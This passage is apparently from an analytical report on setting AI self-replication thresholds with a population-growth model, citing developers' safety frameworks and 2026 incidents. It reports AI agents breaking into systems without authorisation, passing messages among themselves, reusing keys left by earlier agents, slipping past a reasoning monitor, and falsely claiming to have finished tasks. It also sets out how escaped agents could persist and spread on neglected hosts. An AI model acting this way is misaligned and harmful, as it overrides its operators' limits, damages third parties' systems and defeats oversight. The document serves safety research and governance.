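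These figures would imply very different thresholds. For its population to grow, Qwen3.6-27B has to survive for 2.7 hours if every machine it tries is usable. If it spent a full attempt on each unusable machine and survived for 14 days on average, more than 0.8% of machines would have to be usable. That threshold would fall to 0.09% if it survived for 122 days on average, and to 0.03% if it survived for 400.

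However, dwell time is only a rough stand-in for survival time. It leaves out the time defenders need to remove an intruder they have found, which makes it too short, and it leaves out intrusions that nobody ever found. On the other hand, an agent can stop long before anyone detects it, for example when its credentials expire. Some criminals also end their own dwell time by revealing themselves with a ransom demand.

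R depends on the mean survival time, which can be far above the median. If nine in ten agents lasted 14 days and the tenth lasted 400, the median would be 14 days but the mean would be almost 53. The median also changes with the mix of cases. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise in the median from 11 to 14 days to the number of long-undetected intrusions it handled, so the rise doesn't show that companies became slower at finding ordinary intrusions.

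Infections on household devices appear to be shorter-lived where somebody intervenes. The quarantine that removed 92% of Mirai infections within 14 days implies an average lifetime of 5.5 days, if removal happened at a constant rate. An agent that pooled 15 television boxes and set up most of them with a script needed boxes to last three to six days if it could replace lost ones, and 44 to 94 days if it could not. Quarantine at that speed would stop an agent that could not replace lost boxes, but might not stop one that could. The agent would have far more time if providers did nothing.

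The size of a network of hijacked devices is weak evidence of how long each device stays infected. Kimwolf's two million devices could result from 100,000 new infections a day that last 20 days each, or from a million a day that last two. Only the first case would give a pooled agent much time.

### What share of hosts is usable

There is less evidence on v. Kutscher estimates that in 2025 attackers began exploiting a flaw, on average, seven days before its patch came out. Prompt patching therefore can't reduce v to zero. But this average covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and it doesn't measure the share of machines that have such a flaw at any moment, or the share that could also run a model.

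The same data give a reason not to combine the most pessimistic values of v and L. Intruders survive longest on equipment such as routers, which often lacks monitoring software but also has too little storage to hold a model of tens of gigabytes. An estimate that set L to 400 days and counted every vulnerable router in v would assume hosts that can both hide an intruder for that long and store the model, and such hosts barely exist. A copy on a router would need a model running elsewhere, as in the Toronto worm.

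### Detection delays in the 2026 incidents

Several AI agents broke into real systems in 2026, and the dates show how long people took to notice.

| Incident | When the agents acted | When people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI identified its agents' involvement on 20 July |
| Access to an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI by 12 August; the Australian agency on 11 September |
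| Intrusion by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic in August |

These delays range from a few days to about seven months, but they are not survival times. In the Medicare case, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m., according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI later told the agency that it had found no evidence that the agent kept any access. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach only while reviewing past activity. Its email to the agency went unread for almost 36 hours.

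If every machine were usable, R for Qwen3.6-27B would be about 750 with a survival time of 84 days, which is how long the agency took to notice, and about 0.4 with a survival time of the hour or so that the agent spent on the portal.

Anthropic's cases have a similar gap. All four of its intrusions, including the three disclosed in July, came to light through searches of old records. Anthropic reports that each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. Those hours are closer to a survival time but probably too short, because the tests ended on their own. Nobody can tell how much longer the agents would have lasted if they had tried to continue.

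In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI detected the agents' activity quickly but was slow to stop it. Agents compromised an internal OpenAI server on 26 June, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. OpenAI says its staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The company took the server offline on 5 July, after the agents' activity caused it to fail, and resumed testing on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had found a new way to pass messages to one another. OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July, 23 days after the first alert, and shut down the last related version of the model on 29 July. How long an agent survives can therefore depend on whether the person who reads an alert takes it seriously.

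None of these incidents provides a measurement of self-sustaining replication. The agents in the Hugging Face attack came from tests that OpenAI kept starting, so they resembled a population topped up from outside, and their numbers are no evidence about R.

The cases also include only incidents that were detected. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia is investigating why the government's own systems failed to detect it. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents.

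Anthropic and OpenAI both relied on records of their models' work. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records and missed the January intrusion. A later search covered 481 million. OpenAI was using around 7,000 graphics processors to review its records. An escaped agent on a stolen computer would leave no such records with its developer, so it might remain undetected for longer. The developer also couldn't simply switch it off.

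### Defenders who react to numbers

Crawley and Tanaka mention a natural extension of their model, in which larger populations face more detection and so lose a larger fraction of their agents. The simplest version is μ = μ0 + μ1N, where μ0 is the loss fraction when agents are few and μ1 is how much each further agent adds to it. With q as the success rate over all hosts, usable or not, the growth equation becomes

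τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ0 − μ1N)

The population still grows from a small size if κq is above μ0. But it now stops growing when the bracket reaches zero, at

N = (κq − μ0)/μ1

In the earlier example, agents added 10% to their population each hour before losses. The hourly loss rate started at 5% and rose by one percentage point for every 100 agents, so the population levelled off at 500. Doubling the agents' success rate would raise that level to 1,500, while doubling the defenders' reaction to two percentage points per 100 agents would lower it to 250.

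A population like this sustains itself but doesn't grow without limit, so R > 1 no longer separates harmless agents from catastrophic ones. A developer might care more about whether the population levels off at 50 or 50,000. The population stays below a chosen size N* only if κq stays below μ0 + μ1N*. In the example, any κq above 5% allows some growth, but the population exceeds 100 agents only if κq is above 6%, and 1,000 only if it is above 15%. Setting these limits requires estimating μ1, which is even harder than estimating μ0 because nobody has watched defenders respond to a large population of agents.

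Once the population is level, each agent replaces itself once on average, so an observer who estimated R then would get 1 however capable the agents were. The observer could not tell from that estimate how fast the agents would spread if defenders relaxed their efforts.

The level is less stable when defenders react slowly. Suppose losses in the example depend on how many agents were running two days earlier. The population would then rise to about 2,000, roughly four times its level of 500, before the delayed response cut it to a handful of agents, which could die out by chance. A late but forceful response might therefore end an outbreak that a prompt, moderate one would only contain, but the outbreak would first grow much larger.

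Some of the changes defenders make in response to attacks are permanent. After the July attack, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that the company had closed the flaws and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes. If enough organisations learn in this way, the agents' losses keep rising with the total number of past attacks. Their population then eventually shrinks to zero, as the Code Red worm's did because of repairs, instead of levelling off.

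Large numbers could also overwhelm defenders. Suppose agents add 10% an hour and defenders remove 12.5%, so that R is 0.8, but defenders can handle at most 50 removals an hour. A population of 300 would shrink, but one of 600 would add 60 agents an hour and lose only 50. A release of more than 500 agents could therefore grow when a smaller one would die out, even though these agents don't cooperate.

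AI may raise the limit on removals. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. Safety filters on the first models the company tried blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own computers.

### How much of v and L belongs to the agent

Both v and L depend on the agent as well as on defenders, which the objection leaves out. Kutscher suggests that dwell times rose in 2025 because intruders became better at evading defences. Espionage groups also stayed almost nine times as long as the median intruder. Their targets may differ, but choosing a neglected host is itself a skill, and an agent with that skill would have a longer L even if defenders behaved the same way. Better hacking and smaller models also raise v.

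An agent's written reasoning can also affect whether it is detected. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the three intrusions it disclosed in July. One type, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the case involving Claude Mythos 5 because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the target as a simulation. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in any of the incidents, so an agent can evade a monitor without planning to. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

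Agents can also help later agents. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running on another model recovered keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of the internal server. If stopping one agent leaves the next with an easier target, a count of removals overstates what defenders have achieved.

A developer can therefore measure part of v and L by testing several models against the same defenders. The ratio of the models' survival times might hold on other networks, even though the times themselves would not. If a new model lasted three times as long as the old one on the same network, that would be a good reason to expect it to outlast the old one on other networks too. In the variance calculation, tests that removed half of the variance in v and in L would reduce the factor from 28 to 11.

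### Thresholds for named levels of defence

One reply to the objection is to publish a separate threshold for each level of defence instead of a single one. The table does this, assuming that each attempt takes 54 minutes, each success adds one agent, and each unusable host takes up a full attempt. The shares of usable hosts are invented. The three-day survival time is roughly how long the July attack on Hugging Face lasted, and the other survival times are Mandiant's figures for dwell time.

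| Average survival time | Required success rate if 10% of hosts are usable | If 1% are usable | If 0.1% are usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 12% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 14 days | 2.7% | 27% | Impossible |
| 122 days | 0.3% | 3.1% | 31% |
| 400 days | 0.09% | 0.9% | 9.3% |

The table makes the assumptions visible, so anyone who disagrees with them can read a different cell. But it also shows how strong the objection is. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of trials and Opus 4.6 in 81%, and both rates exceed every requirement in the table that is possible to meet. Whether their populations would grow therefore depends entirely on which cell describes the real world, and the large difference between their success rates has no effect.

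That is partly because the test machines were so easy. If real obstacles cut Qwen's success rate to 3.3%, it would pass five of the twelve cells, and a better model would pass more. Thresholds for named levels of defence are therefore most useful when evaluators measure success against each level. Someone still has to decide which cell should trigger a developer's safeguards.

### Assuming weak defence

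A cautious developer could assume weak defences everywhere. With a survival time of 122 days and 1% of hosts usable, the required success rate is 3.1%. Opus 4, released in May 2025, already had a measured success rate of 6% in Palisade's trials. Every more capable model would also exceed the threshold, so a developer could no longer use it to identify which new models needed extra protection.

A threshold that models have already passed may still be correct. Neglected machines exist, and agents might already be able to multiply on them. If so, safeguards on new models would come too late for the open-weight models that people have already downloaded. However, no one has reported a self-sustaining population so far, which is weak evidence that the assumption about defenders is too pessimistic.

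A developer could also underestimate survival time. If it assumed that agents survive for three days because Hugging Face responded within days, it would fail to account for agents that settle in places nobody checks for months.

### Measuring defenders

Since most of the uncertainty lies in v and L, measuring them would help far more than another round of capability tests. Researchers could measure L by placing a harmless program on the networks of organisations that had agreed to the test. The program would transfer large files and keep a graphics processor busy, as an agent would, and the researchers would record how long it took somebody to remove it.

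R depends on the mean survival time, which is hard to estimate from a small sample of organisations. If survival times differ between organisations by a standard deviation of one log10 unit, the tenth of organisations slowest to remove agents would account for about 85% of all the time that agents survived. A sample of 25 organisations would be enough to estimate the typical survival time to within a factor of about 1.6, but two or three of them would largely determine the estimate of the mean. The organisations that never look for intruders are also the least likely to volunteer for the sample.

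Incident reports could cover more cases. Information Age reports that Australia is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome. To be useful in a growth model, each report would need to record when the agent started, when someone noticed it, when it stopped running and whether it came back. Kutscher describes 90 days as the standard period for keeping logs, so many organisations could not supply the start date of a longer intrusion. Keeping logs for longer would improve estimates of L for these long intrusions, where the estimates matter most.

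Any such measurement would also need repeating. Hugging Face changed its alerts within days of being attacked, and an agent's own improvements could shorten or lengthen L before the next survey.

### Following the trend

A developer can avoid estimating L by calculating how long each new model would have to survive and tracking how that time changes. The required survival time is τ/(κsv). If κ and v are the same for two models, they cancel out, so the comparison depends only on the attempt times and success rates.

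On Palisade's test machines, with 54 minutes per attempt, the required time fell from 16 hours for Opus 4 to 5.5 hours for Opus 4.5 and 1.1 hours for Opus 4.6. It halved about every 2.3 months. If 1% of hosts were usable, the required times would be 67 days, 23 days and 4.6 days, so they would have fallen below Mandiant's 14-day median between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

With a steady trend, wrong assumptions about defenders matter much less for predicting a date than for setting a threshold. A tenfold error in v or L is a little over three doublings, so it would shift the date at which the population could sustain itself by about eight months, which is comparable to the gap between model releases. If the required time halved only every six months, the same error would shift the date by about 20 months.

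This trend cannot continue, because a success rate can't exceed 100%. Unless Opus 4.6's successors also worked faster, they could reduce the required survival time from 1.1 hours to no less than 54 minutes. To keep the trend informative, evaluators would need harder targets, including some with active defenders. Otherwise the required survival time would appear to stop falling even as agents kept getting better at finding usable hosts and staying on them.

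## Whether safety frameworks can set replication thresholds this way

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all covered replication in the first versions of their safety frameworks. Within two years, each had either removed it or stopped using it as a trigger for safeguards. None had published a growth calculation to support its threshold, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind had described in words something close to the condition R > 1.

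### The first thresholds

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2023) rated a model's autonomy "Critical" if the model could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal human instruction. The company would then stop developing the model unless safeguards reduced the risk. OpenAI reasoned that such a model would be very difficult to control and might adapt to attempts to shut it down.

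An agent that survives profitably and replicates has to earn enough to cover its running costs and pay for copies, which is close to the income threshold for self-funding agents. "In the wild" implies that it does so despite real defenders. But OpenAI did not specify how many copies an agent had to make or how long it had to last. An agent that averaged half a copy in its lifetime might fit the description, although its population would die out.

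Google DeepMind (2024) described growth more directly. Its "Autonomy level 1" applied to a model that could increase its capacity by obtaining resources without help and keeping more copies of itself running on rented hardware. A population that keeps growing despite losses, without new agents from outside, must have an R above 1. But the definition is too narrow because it only covers rented hardware. Palisade's agents ran on servers they had hacked, so they would not have reached this level however fast they spread.

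Anthropic's 2023 threshold, a 50% pass mark on a set of autonomy tasks, was easier to apply but had no such link to growth. Its role also became unclear. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a LessWrong forum discussion, points out that a later Anthropic evaluation report used 50% on five tasks as a "yellow line", a warning meant to come before the threshold. If the warning and the threshold are at the same level, a developer has no time to prepare between them. Anthropic reported in October 2024 that it had replaced the placeholder tasks in its latest autonomy tests without updating the policy. It also said that some of its tests omitted basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model.

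Shanghai AI Laboratory still tests for replication as a separate risk. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sorts models into green, yellow and red zones for seven risks, including self-replication. Most of the models tested were in the green zone for self-replication, and some reasoning models were in the yellow. Like a pass mark, a zone boundary based on test scores leaves out survival time.

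### Why developers dropped or demoted replication

Anthropic rewrote its policy in October 2024. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the new version mentioned replication only in parentheses, as something that might warrant attention. The old policy was also meant to stop a model from copying its own weights out of the company, while the new one dealt only with security against theft.

Anthropic's autonomy thresholds now concern AI research. In March 2025 it split its AI research threshold into one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatically speeding up progress. Replication does not appear in Anthropic's summaries of its later revisions, up to version 3.3 in May 2026. Since version 3.0, the policy has included Risk Reports that quantify risk across the company's deployed models. An estimate of R would fit in such a report.

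Google DeepMind explained in a footnote to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that it removed the autonomy level because a new section on misaligned models covered most of the advanced risk. For deliberate misuse, the company's threat models suggested that no extra limits on deployment were necessary and that fairly basic protection of the model weights would be adequate, at the second of the security levels defined by RAND, a research institute.

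The new section concerns models that undermine human control, and its main safeguard is to monitor their written reasoning. Monitoring could reduce the number of agents that escape, but it would not limit a copy's survival on a stranger's computer, where Google DeepMind has no monitor. A growth model could test the judgement about misuse, but the footnote gives no estimate of R for a stolen model. Basic security would be easier to justify if that R were well below 1 against ordinary defences than if it were 3.

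Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has no replication level either. It has a level for stealth and situational awareness, which a model reaches when the company can no longer rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control. Google DeepMind then periodically assesses the remaining risk. Stealth also affects survival time, but in the framework it means the ability to get around basic oversight. An agent could be good at evading its developer's monitors and still lose a stolen processor within hours because the owner noticed it was in use.

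In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI demoted replication to a "Research Category" because it considered the threat model not yet mature enough. The framework requires safeguards only for "Tracked Categories", which must meet five criteria: the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would study replication further and might make it a Tracked Category later.

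A growth model would help with the first criterion, since it describes how a few agents could become many. It would help less with measurability, because survival time depends on other people's defences. Growth over weeks is not immediate, so meeting the last criterion would depend on whether defenders could remove the agents once there were many of them.

OpenAI's definition creates two further difficulties. First, it excludes replication that uses capabilities from the Tracked Categories, which include cybersecurity. The agents in the Palisade and Toronto experiments spread by hacking, so they might fall under the cybersecurity category instead. Second, the agents must commit crimes that add up to severe harm as OpenAI defines it. Financial damage of $200 billion, near the bottom of the range that counts, is about ten times the total cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2025. A population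 of agents could sustain itself for years without doing that much damage.

OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, sets a lower bar for harm, covering incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. An example in its highest tier for loss of control is a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". Unlike the earlier wordings, this one explicitly includes defenders. However, a model in that tier must also be better than the most expert humans at most complex projects, so a large population of mediocre agents would not qualify. OpenAI describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

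In August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes measures such as isolating models during research and closely monitoring those used inside the company. In a growth model, these measures would mainly reduce the number of founders and would have little effect on R among agents that had already escaped.

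### What RepliBench can contribute

Developers who wanted to restore a replication threshold would need tests for it. The most detailed published set is RepliBench. AISI designed it using a form of fault tree analysis, a method engineers use to work out which combinations of events could cause a failure. This produced 86 tasks in 20 families. In one family, agents must set up copies of themselves across a network, and the copies must be able to do the same. In another, agents must pass a simulated identity check.

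The models did well where they could use a clearly defined interface. They could rent suitable servers and handle cryptocurrency payments, but every model failed the identity check. They also struggled to set up copies that kept running reliably and to get weights past realistic security. When AISI used the hardest version of each task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on nine task families, down from 15.

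RepliBench's percentages, like the 60% that models reached on AISI's replication tests in 2025, cannot be put into the formula for R, because the chance of completing a whole replication depends on more than the success rate at each step. If replication takes five steps and an agent has an independent 80% chance of completing each, it completes all five in 0.8^5, or 33%, of attempts. If it could try each step up to three times, its success rate would rise to 96%, though each attempt would take longer. Even without retries, the rate could be as high as 80% if the same agents failed at every step and the others failed at none.

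RepliBench's main scores make the conversion harder because they allow ten tries at each task. A score of 80% is consistent with a 15% success rate per try. At that rate, an agent with one try at each of five such steps would complete all five about once in 14,000 attempts, compared with about once in three if its success rate per try were 80%.

An agent can also fail one task completely and still be able to replicate. An agent that cannot pass an identity check may be unable to open a bank account, but it can still spread by breaking into servers, as Palisade's agents did. Because an agent needs only one working route to a new computer, an evaluator who multiplied all the scores together would get zero for an agent that could replicate.

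RepliBench does not measure survival time either. Its persistence tasks include building a system to control a network of machines, but passing that task does not show how many hours it would take someone to find and remove the system. AISI names full replication tests in realistic security environments as a next step and says that they are hard to build because real systems are so complex.

The scores might also be too low. Some models claimed to have finished tasks they had not started, and others refused to continue after noticing they were in a simulation. An agent with real targets, or one whose operator had removed its tendency to refuse, might do better.

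### Whether an agent would try

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) argues that success at copying is a poor measure of risk, because an agent's ability to replicate matters only if it tries. Earlier tests mostly told agents to copy themselves and counted how often they succeeded. The paper's tests gave agents ordinary work, such as keeping an online service running as demand changed, where starting a few extra copies could be a legitimate part of the job. They measured how often the agents made more copies than they needed, and how many more.

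Ranking models by how often their replication attempts succeed can give the opposite order from ranking them by how many unauthorised copies they produce. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model succeeds in 80% of attempts but makes an attempt without instructions only once in a million uses. Another succeeds in 10% of attempts but makes one without instructions once in every thousand uses. Per million uses, the first model produces an average of 0.8 unauthorised copies and the second produces 100.

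In a growth model, the tendency to replicate determines how often populations start, and it can also affect R. If only half of all copies try to replicate, R is half the value calculated from the success rate alone. A threshold for accidental spread should therefore include this tendency, but a threshold for misuse should not, because someone who releases agents deliberately can instruct every copy to keep replicating.

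### Working an example through to a decision

To derive a threshold from a growth model, a developer must first choose an outcome to prevent. METR (2025) notes that there is no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable, so the developer cannot make this choice by calculation. The numbers in the following example are invented unless a source is named.

A developer might decide that 1,000 escaped agents running at once would be unacceptable, and consider a release of ten. If R is 1, the ten agents have a 1% chance of reaching 1,000 under the same birth-death process as before. The developer accepts that chance and sets its limit at R = 1. If it had chosen 100 agents as the unacceptable number, the chance at R = 1 would be 10%, and it would have to lower the limit to about 0.96 to bring the chance back to 1%. The choice of unacceptable number therefore makes little difference to the limit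 in this range.

The developer next has to name a level of defence, and chooses company networks with ordinary monitoring. In a survey of such networks, an intruding program survived for an average of 72 hours and 2% of hosts were usable. The agent takes one hour for a full attempt and three minutes to reject an unsuitable host. It meets 49 unsuitable hosts for every usable one, so each full attempt takes about 3.45 hours including the search, and the agent has time for about 21 in 72 hours. To replace itself, it needs to succeed in one of them, a success rate of 4.8%.

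The table shows the success rate above which a population would grow, for other survival times and for faster agents.

| Average survival time | Agent as described | Full attempts twice as fast | Rejections three times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 14.4% | 12.3% | 7.6% |
| 72 hours | 4.8% | 4.1% | 2.5% |
| 216 hours | 1.6% | 1.4% | 0.8% |

In this example, an agent gains much more from rejecting unsuitable hosts quickly than from attacking usable ones quickly. A test with only usable hosts would not measure the more important skill.

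Agents that rent their computing need a separate calculation that uses income instead of the success rate. At the costs used earlier, they must earn $3.24 an hour if they survive for 100 hours on average. The developer's model earns 40 cents an hour in tests, so the developer can set this route aside for now.

The developer then measures the model's success rate against targets with the defences it has named, using the best available agent software and a version of the model that doesn't refuse. OpenAI does something similar in its tests for Tracked Categories, to approximate what an attacker could get from a model. The agent succeeds in eight of 400 trials, or 2%, and the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3.6%. The best estimate of R is about 0.42. If the survey of defenders is correct, R is probably no higher than 0.75.

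But the developer believes that agents could survive up to three times as long as the survey found, so it divides the required success rate by three, which gives a threshold of 1.6%. The measured rate of 2% is above that, so the developer treats the model as over the threshold, keeps its weights private and strengthens the security around them, even though its best estimate is that the population would shrink.

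OpenAI already applies a rule of this kind in other areas. It has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. In the example, the developer could avoid the extra safeguards by learning more about defenders. If a larger survey reduced the possible error in survival time from a factor of 3 to 1.3, the threshold would rise to 3.7%, just above the 3.6% limit on the model's success rate.

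Developers may also consider which models other people can already obtain. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if another company releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections, as long as doing so does not meaningfully increase overall risk. Such comparisons are risky near a growth threshold. If an available open-weight model has an R of 0.9 and the new one has an R of 1.1, the two might look equally capable in a test, but only the new model's population would be expected to grow.

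Finally, the developer has to decide when to repeat the estimate. On Palisade's test machines, the survival time that Claude Opus models needed fell by half about every 2.3 months. If the developer's next models improved that quickly, the best estimate of R would pass 1 in about three months. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its evaluations from three months to six. At the same rate of improvement, R could rise sixfold over six months, so the developer would need a margin of six for the interval alone.

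Anthropic's experience suggests that such a margin is hard to calculate. Its first policy required tests to leave room for a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic later admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin, and that it could not predict one with confidence using its techniques.

### How nuclear engineers set their margin

Nuclear engineers' equivalent of R is the effective multiplication factor, k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If k stays above 1, the chain reaction grows. A typical US limit for k in racks that store used reactor fuel is 0.95, with 95% confidence that the true value is no higher, even if pure water floods the racks.

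A margin of 5% is enough for storing nuclear fuel because physicists have measured how readily neutrons cause fission in each material, and engineers can check their calculations against experiments. These constants don't change when a new product comes out. Engineers also control much of the environment, including the shape of the racks and the spacing of the fuel, whereas an AI developer has no control over strangers' computers.

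In the previous section's illustration, R is uncertain by a factor of 28. An equivalent margin for agents would then require a best estimate below about 1/240 to give 95% confidence that R was below 1. If tests against the same defenders reduced the uncertainty to a factor of 11, the limit would be about 1/50. If the usable share and survival time were known exactly, it would be about 0.3, which developers might be able to work with.

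One nuclear method could be applied to AI agents more easily. When engineers assemble a reactor's fuel, they place a steady source of neutrons beside it and measure how much the fuel multiplies them. The multiplication is 1/(1 − k), where k is the average number of new fissions each fission causes, so engineers can see k approaching 1 before the reaction can sustain itself. The same formula gives the size of an agent population topped up from outside.

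Evaluators could add agents to a closed, defended network at a steady rate and count how many were running. If they added ten per generation and the population settled at 50, R would be 0.8. They could estimate R without letting a population become self-sustaining, as long as they stopped adding agents if the number kept rising. The estimate would apply only to that network's defenders.

### Other ways to set a threshold

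Developers could rely on thresholds for general autonomy or AI research, assuming that a model would cross those before it could sustain a population. They would then not need to estimate anything about defenders. Palisade's results are a reason to doubt the assumption. Qwen3.6-27B, a model small enough to run on one high-end processor, copied itself to easy targets in 33% of trials, although there is no evidence that it could automate a laboratory's research. If poorly protected machines are common enough, a population could grow from models far below an AI research threshold.

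Anthropic's AI research threshold already depends on uncertain judgements, as a replication threshold would. In February 2026 the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

Cybersecurity thresholds are a better substitute for replication thresholds when agents spread by hacking. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. That level requires strong safeguards whether or not the model can replicate, so a separate replication threshold would add little for Astra.

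A replication threshold would add more for weaker models. OpenAI's lower cybersecurity level, High, applies to a model that can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or automate the discovery and use of important flaws. An agent that uses default passwords to enter neglected machines might do neither, but it could still have an R above 1 if enough of those machines could run it. Cybersecurity thresholds also don't cover agents that rent computers honestly with money they have earned.

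A third option is to prohibit unauthorised replication regardless of its rate. At a 2024 meeting in Beijing, scientists from China and Western countries proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. A ban doesn't require an estimate of survival time, and it covers small populations that could do harm before dying out. Developers could treat a single unauthorised copy as an incident that requires them to stop and investigate.

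The effect of such a ban depends on its wording. If it covers the ability to replicate, as in the Beijing proposal, nearly every model that copied itself in Palisade's tests would break it, including open-weight models that people have already downloaded. If it covers only the act, a developer can comply until the first incident. Tests also can't prove that a model never replicates without permission. To show with 95% confidence that it does so less than once in a million uses, an evaluator would need about three million trials with no cases. Developers can therefore use a ban to decide how to respond to an unauthorised copy, but not to determine how much protection a model needs before release.

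The companies still rely on expert judgement. OpenAI combines its test results with "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and Google DeepMind says its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Experts can consider evidence that doesn't fit a formula, such as an intrusion that looked unusually skilful. But outsiders cannot easily check their conclusions. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, criticises the company's framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

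A growth model could make that judgement easier to check without replacing it. A developer could ask each expert to estimate the usable share, the survival time and the success rate against a named level of defence, rather than just asking whether an AI model is dangerous, and publish the answers. Two experts might agree that the AI model succeeds in 2% of attempts but disagree about whether agents would last three days or three weeks. The developer would then know that more tests of the AI model were unlikely to settle the disagreement and that it needed better data on how quickly defenders remove intruders.
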